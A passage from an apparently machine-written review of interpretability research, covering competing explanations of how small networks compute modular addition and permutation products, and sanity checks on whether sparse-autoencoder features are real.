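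Adding heads to Wang's circuit recovered most of the missing errors. The team searched for heads to add and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, where the model made 225 errors. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on those errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the subject's name, by an amount that lowered accuracy on correct answers equally, reached 20.4%. The successful extension was large, however, adding 63 heads at particular positions to a circuit that had 26.

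Many of the recovered errors depended on which object was being given. In the 137 prompts whose errors the extension had newly reproduced, the team replaced the information that the added heads drew from the object with information from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of them. When the team held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Their three-step procedure, which uses only the names, remains a good account of how GPT-2 small gets these sentences right, but the model's choice of name also depends on the object.

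## Modular addition in small networks, 2023–2025

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at some number n, as the hours do on a clock, so with n = 12, 9 + 5 = 2. A one-layer network can learn it, and researchers can run all n² possible inputs. This lets them come much closer to a complete account of the network than they can with GPT-2 small, where no complete account exists to check the indirect-object circuit against. Researchers have still disagreed about how networks trained on modular addition find the answer.

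### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for n = 113. The network soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100%. To explain this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, the team worked out what the trained network computes.

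In their account, the embedding (the list of numbers with which a token enters the network) places each number a on a circle at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/n, and the whole number k is called the frequency. The network then combines the coordinates of a and b with two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

At each frequency w, the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. The closest wrong answers score 0.998 at a single frequency, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies. A wrong answer that scores nearly 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

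This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely matched a formula made of sines and cosines of a single frequency and their pairwise products. These results show that the network multiplies a function of a by a function of b, but not where it does so. Nanda and colleagues wrote that the attention and MLP layers perform the multiplication together.

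### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza. Both start by placing numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour circle with 30° per hour, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.

The Clock adds the angles to get 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, or 2 o'clock. The identities above give (0.5, 0.866), the coordinates of the point at 60°.

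The Pizza averages the two points, (0, −1) and (−0.866, 0.5), to get (−0.433, −0.25). This point lies inside the circle at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. Other pairs that add to 2 fall on the same line through the centre. For example, 1 + 1 and 11 + 3 both give points at 30°, directly opposite 210°. The lines for different totals divide the disc into slices.

Doubling an angle takes only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily because its neurons apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a point (x, y), one approximation is

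(|x| − |y|, (|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2).

Here it gives (0.183, 0.354), which is at about 63°, so the nearest hour is 2. Trained networks use more neurons and get closer.

The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 4 and 10 is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. This weakness appears as an extra factor in the score:

Clock score = cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

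The factor is 0.5 for 9 + 5 and zero for 4 + 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With n = 59, one Pizza network answered 32.8% of sums correctly using one circle and 91.4% using three.

Zhong's team compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention weights were always equal. With equal weights, attention can only add the embeddings, not multiply them, and the team considered that multiplication crucial to the Clock. The team distinguished the networks with two metrics. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to changes in the two embeddings, and is close to 100% if the network uses only their sum. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct logit among input pairs (a, b) with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is close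 to 0 if a − b determines the logit, as in the Pizza.

| Metric | Equal attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When the team isolated one circle in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula 75%. The Clock formula can explain at most 8/π², or about 81%, of the variation in pure Pizza logits. Nanda's team found that it explained 95% in their network, so that network did not produce pure Pizza logits.

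Networks between the two extremes switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. After several attempts, the team also found a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that met their definition of a Pizza. The classification requires circular embeddings, which only 34% of the one-layer transformers had.

The result troubled researchers who hoped for universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits. These networks were trained on the same task and differed only in their attention, yet they appeared to use different algorithms.

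### Waves and remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that all these networks share one algorithm. They examined pre-activations, the numbers that neurons compute before applying ReLU. In the first layer, almost every neuron fitted a wave in a plus a wave in b:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

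The phases φ and ψ determine where each wave peaks. The formula contains no products, unlike the earlier formulas from Nanda and colleagues, which described neurons after ReLU. Both fits can be right if ReLU introduces the products, since applying a nonlinear function to a sum creates products, just as (x + y)² contains 2xy.

McCracken's team also replaced the first-layer neurons with their fitted waves. The networks, including transformers with ordinary attention, remained accurate in most of the training settings the team tried. Later layers of deeper transformers also needed terms that depend directly on a + b.

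McCracken and colleagues compared the shared algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders can identify it. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A wave can carry similar information. With n = 66, a wave of frequency 6 repeats exactly every 11 numbers, so its height depends only on the remainder after division by 11. With n = 67, which is prime, the same wave only nearly repeats, and its heights at 0, 11 and 22 are 1, 0.996 and 0.982. The team calls a group of numbers like 0, 11 and 22, where the wave has nearly the same height, an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one of these groups, and several frequencies together identify the answer.

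They proved that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 113, their bound implies that four random frequencies, one fewer than Nanda's network used, have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a lead over every other answer equal to 10% of the correct answer's score.

The evidence for the waves is stronger than the evidence for the comparison with remainders. With n = 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact remainders. But they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't, and the team found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a closer match to remainders in a language model, where some neurons specialise in remainders after division by 2 and others after division by 5.

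At this stage, McCracken and colleagues treated the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out the same general algorithm. They conjectured that approximate cosets would also explain networks trained on other groups, such as permutation groups.

### The same disc in both networks

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They took all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency and analysed their pre-activations together. In a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published, two principal components explained over 99% of the variation. When plotted on these two components, the input pairs in both networks formed a disc, as the Pizza's averages do.

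The evidence for this is that the pairs filled the inside of the circle as well as the rim, whereas the Clock would put every pair on the rim. The 99% figure is not enough to show it, because the Clock's circle would also need only two components.

Their theorem explains the disc. It assumes that each neuron's pre-activation is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two phases match within each neuron, every pre-activation is a weighted sum of two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, so they lie in a disc. If the phases vary independently, the neurons need four quantities, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the pairs (a, b) lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added, formed the torus.

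The team trained 703 networks of each of four types to see which case occurs. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons had their strongest response when a and b were nearly equal, as expected if the phases match.

The theorem can't rule out the Clock, because it assumes pre-activations without products and the Clock requires products. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well the waves fit real networks, so the replacement experiment by McCracken's team is particularly important.

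The phases also show why a network's output is a poor guide to its algorithm. Suppose a network has many neurons with evenly spread phases, and each neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). If φ and ψ always match, the neurons' combined output is proportional to the Pizza score. If they vary independently, it is proportional to the Clock score, even in a network with no attention. Zhong and colleagues had seen a sign of this in a network without attention that received its embeddings side by side and had very high distance irrelevance. Their metrics can show that a network isn't a Pizza, but not that its attention computes the angle of the sum.

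### Whether the disc refutes the Clock

The two claims concern different places in the network. The Clock claim, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state it, is that the attention output encodes the angle of a + b. The disc appears one step later, in the pre-activations:

pre-activations = W × (embedding of b + attention output) + constant.

The matrix W can't turn products of waves back into separate waves. If the attention output held only the angle of the sum, the pre-activations would contain no separate wave in a and could not form the disc. The disc is therefore good evidence against a pure Clock in the network where it appears.

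Attention may still compute products that W removes, and these could reach the logits by bypassing the MLP. That route didn't matter much in Nanda's network, where blocking it left accuracy unchanged. Some products do get through W. Moisescu-Pareja's team report that a few first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. In Nanda's network, two of the four heads approximately computed products, while the other two amplified the embeddings.

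The disc also does not fully explain Zhong's measurements. If every group of neurons formed a perfect disc, the correct logit would depend almost entirely on a − b and distance irrelevance would be low, but Zhong's Clock example scored 0.85. Something else must shape that network's output, possibly the weak products from attention.

The larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics, but in their table they label the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong". The difference was 0.775 on a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Neither metric always distinguished the two kinds.

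The two corrections are not independent, because all five people who wrote the Chinese-remainder paper also worked on the disc paper, whose theorem depends on the earlier paper's wave formula. The 703 networks of each type also had different training settings from Zhong's networks. A conference presentation of the combined account, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, goes too far in describing the case as fully resolved.

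Most likely, attention mainly adds the two embeddings and ReLU does most of the multiplying. This differs from the account by Zhong's team, which placed the multiplication in attention, but it doesn't change Nanda's formulas, because Nanda's team had never assigned the multiplication to attention alone.

### Work in 2026

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate support for ReLU's role. In its networks without attention, each neuron had one frequency, and the phase of its output weights was twice the phase of its input weights, which equals φ + ψ when the two input phases match. The phases were also spread evenly within each frequency, so the neurons' individual errors largely cancelled. Because these networks have no attention, results from them can't settle whether the Clock exists.

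Researchers still use both descriptions. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses the torus account to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network fail. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, present the Clock as the "canonical solution" but note that other set-ups may produce other algorithms.

Researchers have also used the Clock to explain modular multiplication. Earlier studies had found networks using all frequencies at once and inferred a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the spread of frequencies to the choice of waves, which suited addition but not multiplication. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. With n = 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When researchers rewrote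 the numbers as exponents, only a few frequencies remained and the network's procedure became addition on a circle. As with black and white discs in Othello, the representation had looked complicated because researchers were describing it with the wrong variable.

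## Multiplying permutations: three explanations of one network, 2023–2024

Modular addition is one case of a broader task, combining two elements of a mathematical group. Another case is combining two permutations, or rearrangements of a list. The Clock and the Pizza came from networks with different attention, but three teams that trained the same kind of network to combine permutations still described three different procedures.

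### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation of five items can be written as a list. The list b = 5 1 4 3 2 sends 1 to 5, 2 to 1, 3 to 4, 4 to 3 and 5 to 2. Multiplying two permutations means applying the right one first and then the left. If a = 3 1 2 5 4, then b sends 5 to 2 and a sends 2 to 1, so ab sends 5 to 1. The full product ab is 4 3 5 2 1, while ba is 4 5 1 2 3, so the order matters. Five items have 120 permutations, which makes 14,400 ordered pairs.

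A subgroup is a set of permutations that contains the products and inverses of all its members. One example is the 24 permutations that keep 5 in fifth place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. Multiplying this subgroup on the left gives five cosets, which sort the permutations by the number in fifth place. Multiplying on the right sorts them by the position of 5. The 60 even permutations, which take an even number of swaps to produce, form another subgroup, and the 60 odd ones are its other coset.

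A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. With three items, 2 1 3 times 3 2 1 is 3 1 2, and in matrices (with semicolons between rows)

(0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1) × (0 0 1; 0 1 0; 1 0 0) = (0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0).

Each column shows where one item goes. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the number of items that stay in place, so it is highest for the permutation that moves nothing.

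These permutation matrices have one redundant dimension, because rearranging a list of equal numbers leaves it unchanged. For five items, removing that dimension turns the 5×5 matrices into 4×4 ones, called the standard representation, and lowers every trace by one. The standard representation is irreducible, meaning it can't be split into smaller representations. The sign representation, which assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, is also irreducible. Permutations of five items have seven irreducible representations.

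### The network

The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one, then applies ReLU. The logit for a candidate answer c is a weighted sum over the neurons:

logit(c) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(c) × ReLU(Lᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(b)).

Some versions also add a constant for each c. The network shows the same grokking as in modular addition when trained on 40% of the pairs. A complete explanation has to describe the functions L, R and U, and show why the sum is largest when c = ab.

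### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network converts a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with every candidate c. The score for c is the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, where ρ is the representation. This equals the trace for the permutation abc⁻¹, which leaves every element in place if and only if c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the procedure becomes the one Nanda's team had described.

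Their main network relied on the sign and standard representations. They gave four lines of evidence:

1. **Logits.** The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Using only this approximation lowered the test loss by 70%.
2. **Input and output weights.** Entries of the two kinds of matrix explained almost all the variation in L and R, and 94% of the variation in U.
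3. **Hidden neurons.** Seven neurons dealt only with the sign representation and 119 only with the standard one, while two never fired. The researchers could reconstruct the matrix for ab from the activations almost perfectly.
4. **Ablations.** Removing the directions that carried the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Removing the directions for a and b separately had no effect.

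Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in seven groups, in transformers as well as in this simpler network. The gap in their account is the multiplication itself. They worked out how ReLU neurons multiply only for signs, where s and t are each +1 or −1:

ReLU(s+t) + ReLU(−s−t) − ReLU(s−t) − ReLU(t−s) = 2st.

For larger matrices, they expected the network to do something similar.

The reconstruction in the third line does little to fill this gap. Each logit is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If the logits follow the trace formula, the entries of the matrix for ab are weighted sums of the logits, and therefore of the activations. A researcher could recover the matrix from any network with those logits, however the network arrived at them. As with the probes in earlier disputes, the reconstruction shows that the information is present but not how the network computed it.

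An appendix to the paper contains a hint of the rival explanation. When Chughtai and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the permutations clustered by the cosets of a subgroup with 12 members. The subgroup changed from run to run and the plotting method is partly random, so they found it hard to tell whether the pattern was meaningful.

### Detecting cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that it did. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. They noticed that the permutations gave one neuron only a few distinct input values, one for each coset of a subgroup. They then measured how much each neuron's input varied within the cosets of every subgroup (156 subgroups for five items and 1,455 for six). For most neurons, the variation within the cosets of the best-fitting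 subgroup was less than a millionth of the total.

One of their examples is a neuron that detects whether the product has the number 1 in fifth place. It uses these values:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, by the position of the number 1 in the left permutation | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R, by the number in fifth place in the right permutation | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the earlier example, a = 3 1 2 5 4 has its 1 in second place, which gives 2. The fifth number of b = 5 1 4 3 2 is 2, which gives −2. The total is zero, and ab = 4 3 5 2 1 does have 1 in fifth place. This works in general because the right-hand permutation sends 5 to a number k, and the product sends 5 to 1 only if the left-hand permutation then sends k to 1.

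A total other than zero means that the product does not have 1 in fifth place. If the total is positive, the neuron fires and raises the logits of permutations with a different number there. Of the 25 combinations of values, five give a total of zero, ten give a positive total and ten give a negative one. ReLU turns the negative totals into zero, so the neuron does not fire for ten of the 20 combinations that would rule out a 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed can fire for those. With detectors for all 25 pairings of a number with a position, the network can identify any permutation without multiplying matrices.

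### The four lines of evidence again

The ablation results fit both accounts. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. Chughtai and colleagues had shown by ablation that the directions they identified were necessary, but a coset circuit would use those directions too.

The logits also fit both accounts. For the standard representation, the trace for abc⁻¹ is the number of positions where ab and c agree, minus one. A network that counts how many of the 25 cosets contain both ab and c computes the number of agreements directly. Both procedures therefore rank the answers the same way, so a correlation between logits and traces cannot distinguish them.

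Stander and colleagues could replicate the other two lines of evidence only for the sign representation. They found no table of matrices in the input or output weights and no indication that the neurons multiplied matrices. They did see the weights concentrate on particular irreducible representations, but attributed this to the cosets. That explanation was incomplete, because a function that is constant on a subgroup's cosets can usually involve several representations. They said they could not explain why each circuit used only one.

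The matrix account did not predict the concentration on cosets, or that neurons for the same coset would have similar output weights. Those weights had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups.

The team became confident in its account only after a series of interventions. One replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that negative totals would count too. If neurons detect cosets by whether a total is zero, the change should make every neuron a better detector. The average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The team called this a "very strange property" that the matrix account did not predict.

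### Permuting a set of vectors

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that connects the two accounts. The structure is easiest to picture with four items. Their standard representation consists of rotation and reflection matrices in three dimensions, which move the corners of a regular tetrahedron onto one another just as the permutations move the items. For five items, the matrices do the same to five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

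In their account, each neuron has two vectors from this set, p and q, and all the neurons in a circuit share a fixed direction v:

L(a) = p·ρ(a)v, R(b) = −v·ρ(b)q, U(c) = −p·ρ(c)q.

Applying the inverse of a to p gives a vector in the set, and L(a) is that vector's component along v. Applying b to q also gives a vector in the set, and R(b) is minus that vector's component along v. L(a) and R(b) cancel if the two vectors are the same, which happens when ab moves q to p.

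Stander's neuron has exactly this form when p is the vector for item 1, q is the vector for item 5, and the five heights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. These values reproduce both rows of the table above and explain why one row is the negative of the other.

When a neuron fires, its output weights penalise every candidate c that moves q to p. The correct answer receives no penalty, because the neurons that could penalise it have a total of zero. For any other c, the permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹ moves at least one vector, and if the heights are all different, it must move at least one vector higher. The penalty for c is the total upward movement. With the heights above, swapping two neighbouring vectors gives a penalty of 2, and swapping the highest and lowest gives 8. The trace formula treats every swap alike, which may be one reason it explained only 84.8% of the variation in Chughtai's logits.

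Both earlier observations follow from this account. L, R and U are weighted sums of the entries of a single representation's matrices, as Chughtai's team found. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander's team found, because all the permutations that leave q in place have the same effect on it. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any function with both properties has this form. They added a description of how the neurons fit together, with a common direction v, a neuron for every pair of vectors, and output weights that match the inputs.

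The account also helps explain why networks in the first paper learned the standard representation much more often than another one with 4×4 matrices. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation permutes has five members, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. For the other representation, the smallest set has ten members, so a full circuit needs 100 of the network's 128 neurons. Wu and colleagues say that the size of the smallest set correctly orders all the representations by how often networks learn them. The middle of that ordering is less certain, because Chughtai and colleagues described three of the representations there as about equally common.

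*Math for AI safety* (2026) still gives the older description, in which these networks compute products with a subset of the irreducible representations, and notes that the subset varies with the random seed. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues offer a theory of why a neuron ends up with one representation, which Stander's team could not explain. They analysed a similar network that squares its totals instead of applying ReLU and trains on every pair. They proved that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different), and that its weights reduce to products of two vectors, like p and v above. The theorem does not show that the vectors form a finite set which the matrices permute, so it supports Wu's description of individual neurons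 more than that of the whole circuit.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested their account with compact proofs, a method Gross and colleagues had introduced in 2024. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A verifier could meet this requirement by always returning 0%, which would be useless, or by running the network on all 14,400 pairs, which would give the exact accuracy without needing an explanation. A good explanation should allow a high bound with less computation than running every pair.

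The verifiers work in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Calculate a minimum for the correct answer's lead over every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a maximum for how much the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the minimum lead exceeds the maximum reduction. The real network must answer these correctly.

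Under Wu's account, the second step takes little compute. In the idealised network, the penalties depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the correct answer has the same lead for every pair and the verifier needs to check only one pair. The coset account constrains the weights less. Many choices of L and R cancel on the right coset, but some of them also leave the total close to zero on other inputs, where the neuron should fire strongly. The verifier has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify.

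The team trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. Testing them on every pair of permutations took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%.

| Explanation given to the verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cosets | 0% |
| Permuted vectors, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Permuted vectors, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% |

The verifier for the new account took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time needed to find the explanation. The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Among the failures, the researchers found 45 networks that did not fit their account. In some, the direction v differed between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Networks with an inconsistent v also tended to have higher losses and larger weights, so training may have left them with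 a poorer solution.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they understand only "roughly half" of the networks they examined. Their account did not fit 78% of the networks trained on another group, the even permutations of five items. Yet all the networks trained on permutations of five items had the two properties that the earlier papers reported. Those properties therefore cannot be the full explanation, and the failed proofs revealed this gap.

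A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is for it, because the result also depends on how someone translates the informal explanation into a verifier. Wu and colleagues concede that their verifier for the coset account may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Their own account also failed to give a useful guarantee when they tried to bound the loss instead of the accuracy. The 0% shows that they couldn't turn the coset account into a proof, but neurons may still detect cosets.

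### The interventions where no cosets exist

The strongest evidence about Stander's interventions came from running them on networks where the coset account could not be true. Wu and colleagues trained 128 networks to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the integers modulo 53 have no subgroups except the whole group and the one containing only zero, so there are no useful cosets to detect. The table compares their results with Stander's.

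| Intervention | Permutations: accuracy | Permutations: loss | Addition modulo 53: accuracy | Addition modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the signs of L and R | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
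| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both sets of networks, so the results that Stander's team had counted as evidence for cosets would have appeared without cosets. Some of these results were never specific to cosets. For instance, swapping the embeddings should damage any network that has learned different weights for its two inputs.

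Even the effect of replacing ReLU with the absolute value has a simpler explanation. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. In Wu's circuit, the x terms cancel when summed over the neurons, so the logits depend only on the |x|/2 terms. The replacement therefore doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already nearly always right more confident.

This is enough to explain the size of the drop. If k wrong answers are about equally close to the correct one, a small loss is roughly k·e⁻ᵐ, where m is the correct answer's lead. Doubling the lead turns a loss ℓ into about ℓ²/k. The square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is 3.9 × 10⁻¹², so the reported 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ corresponds to about ten close wrong answers, a plausible number out of 119. For addition, the square of 0.0711 is 0.0051, near the measured 0.0045. The calculation is only approximate because these losses are averages over many networks.

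Stander's account was about exact subgroups of permutations, and an intervention that gives the same result when these are absent cannot show that a network uses them. The interventions might instead detect something that both kinds of network share, such as the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues later described, which exist even when the modulus is prime. The direct measurement of the neurons' values is better evidence for Stander's account, but Wu's account also explains it.

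## Features found by sparse autoencoders, 2023–2026

Researchers studying permutation networks could list every subgroup in advance and check each one. Nobody has such a list for a language model, but a sparse autoencoder can extract candidate features from the model's activations without one. Sparse autoencoders became one of the field's most popular tools, and researchers have since disputed whether the features they find are present in the network or are artifacts of the autoencoder.

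### How a sparse autoencoder works

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and using only a few at a time. If so, each activation x is a sum of a few directions from a long list. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover that list.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network with two steps. Its encoder turns x into a long list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild x:

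f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Each entry in f, together with its direction, is a latent. In the original design, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so pushes most latents to zero. The directions have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some later designs limit the number of active latents instead. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input, and BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch. None of these objectives depends on what the network does with x afterwards.

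In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer and found latents for patterns such as DNA sequences and legal language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues credit them with conjecturing that a large enough dictionary might reveal a model's "true features". In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

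The rival hypothesis is that a latent reflects the training text or the sparsity objective, and that the network doesn't use it as a unit. A latent could be easy to interpret whether or not the network uses it that way.

### Latents from untrained networks

Researchers often score latents automatically. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes it, and a model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active. Bricken's team tested these scores on networks with random weights, as Adebayo's team had done with saliency maps, and found that the scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

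Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had their original weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, the team gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it appeared, so no token had a stable representation. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

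In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored more clearly above the randomised ones.

An autoencoder can find a latent for "cat" in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about cats. This is probably because text is already sparse, since any given word is rare. Suppose x = Dz, where z lists the words present and D holds a direction for each. A random weight matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions, so an autoencoder can still find the one for "cat". Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more.

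In the trained model, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while most latents in the randomised models responded to only one token or a few. Training therefore adds something that autoencoders detect but the average interpretability score does not measure. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

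### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They froze the decoder directions at random values in one baseline and froze a random encoder in another. In a third, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

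This third baseline almost matched fully trained autoencoders. One baseline autoencoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. The baseline matched or beat the fully trained version on a test of editing single facts through latents.

It's misleading to treat this baseline as close to random, because each latent could move a long way towards a real feature while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random one. A latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

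The fully frozen versions are a fairer comparison, and they did worse. For one design, the trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variation in the activations, compared with 58% for the frozen decoder and 60% for the frozen encoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. But among tens of thousands of random latents, some will match a concept by luck, and a probe using only the best latent from a frozen encoder still reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for full training and 0.50 for guessing.

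Korznikov's team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them common features. Twenty active features interfere heavily in 100 dimensions, so the test may be harder than recovering features from a real model. Recovery was still possible when all the features were equally common, since TopK then found 99.9% of them. In that same setting, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 but explained about 67% of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

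### A latent that misses the word "short"

A latent can track something the network uses and still have a misleading description. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the word "short" appears. With one latent for each direction, both are active at 1 and reconstruct the activation perfectly, with an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the second latent's direction instead points halfway between the two, that latent can reconstruct the activation perfectly on its own at a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for "short", although it still fires for "snake".

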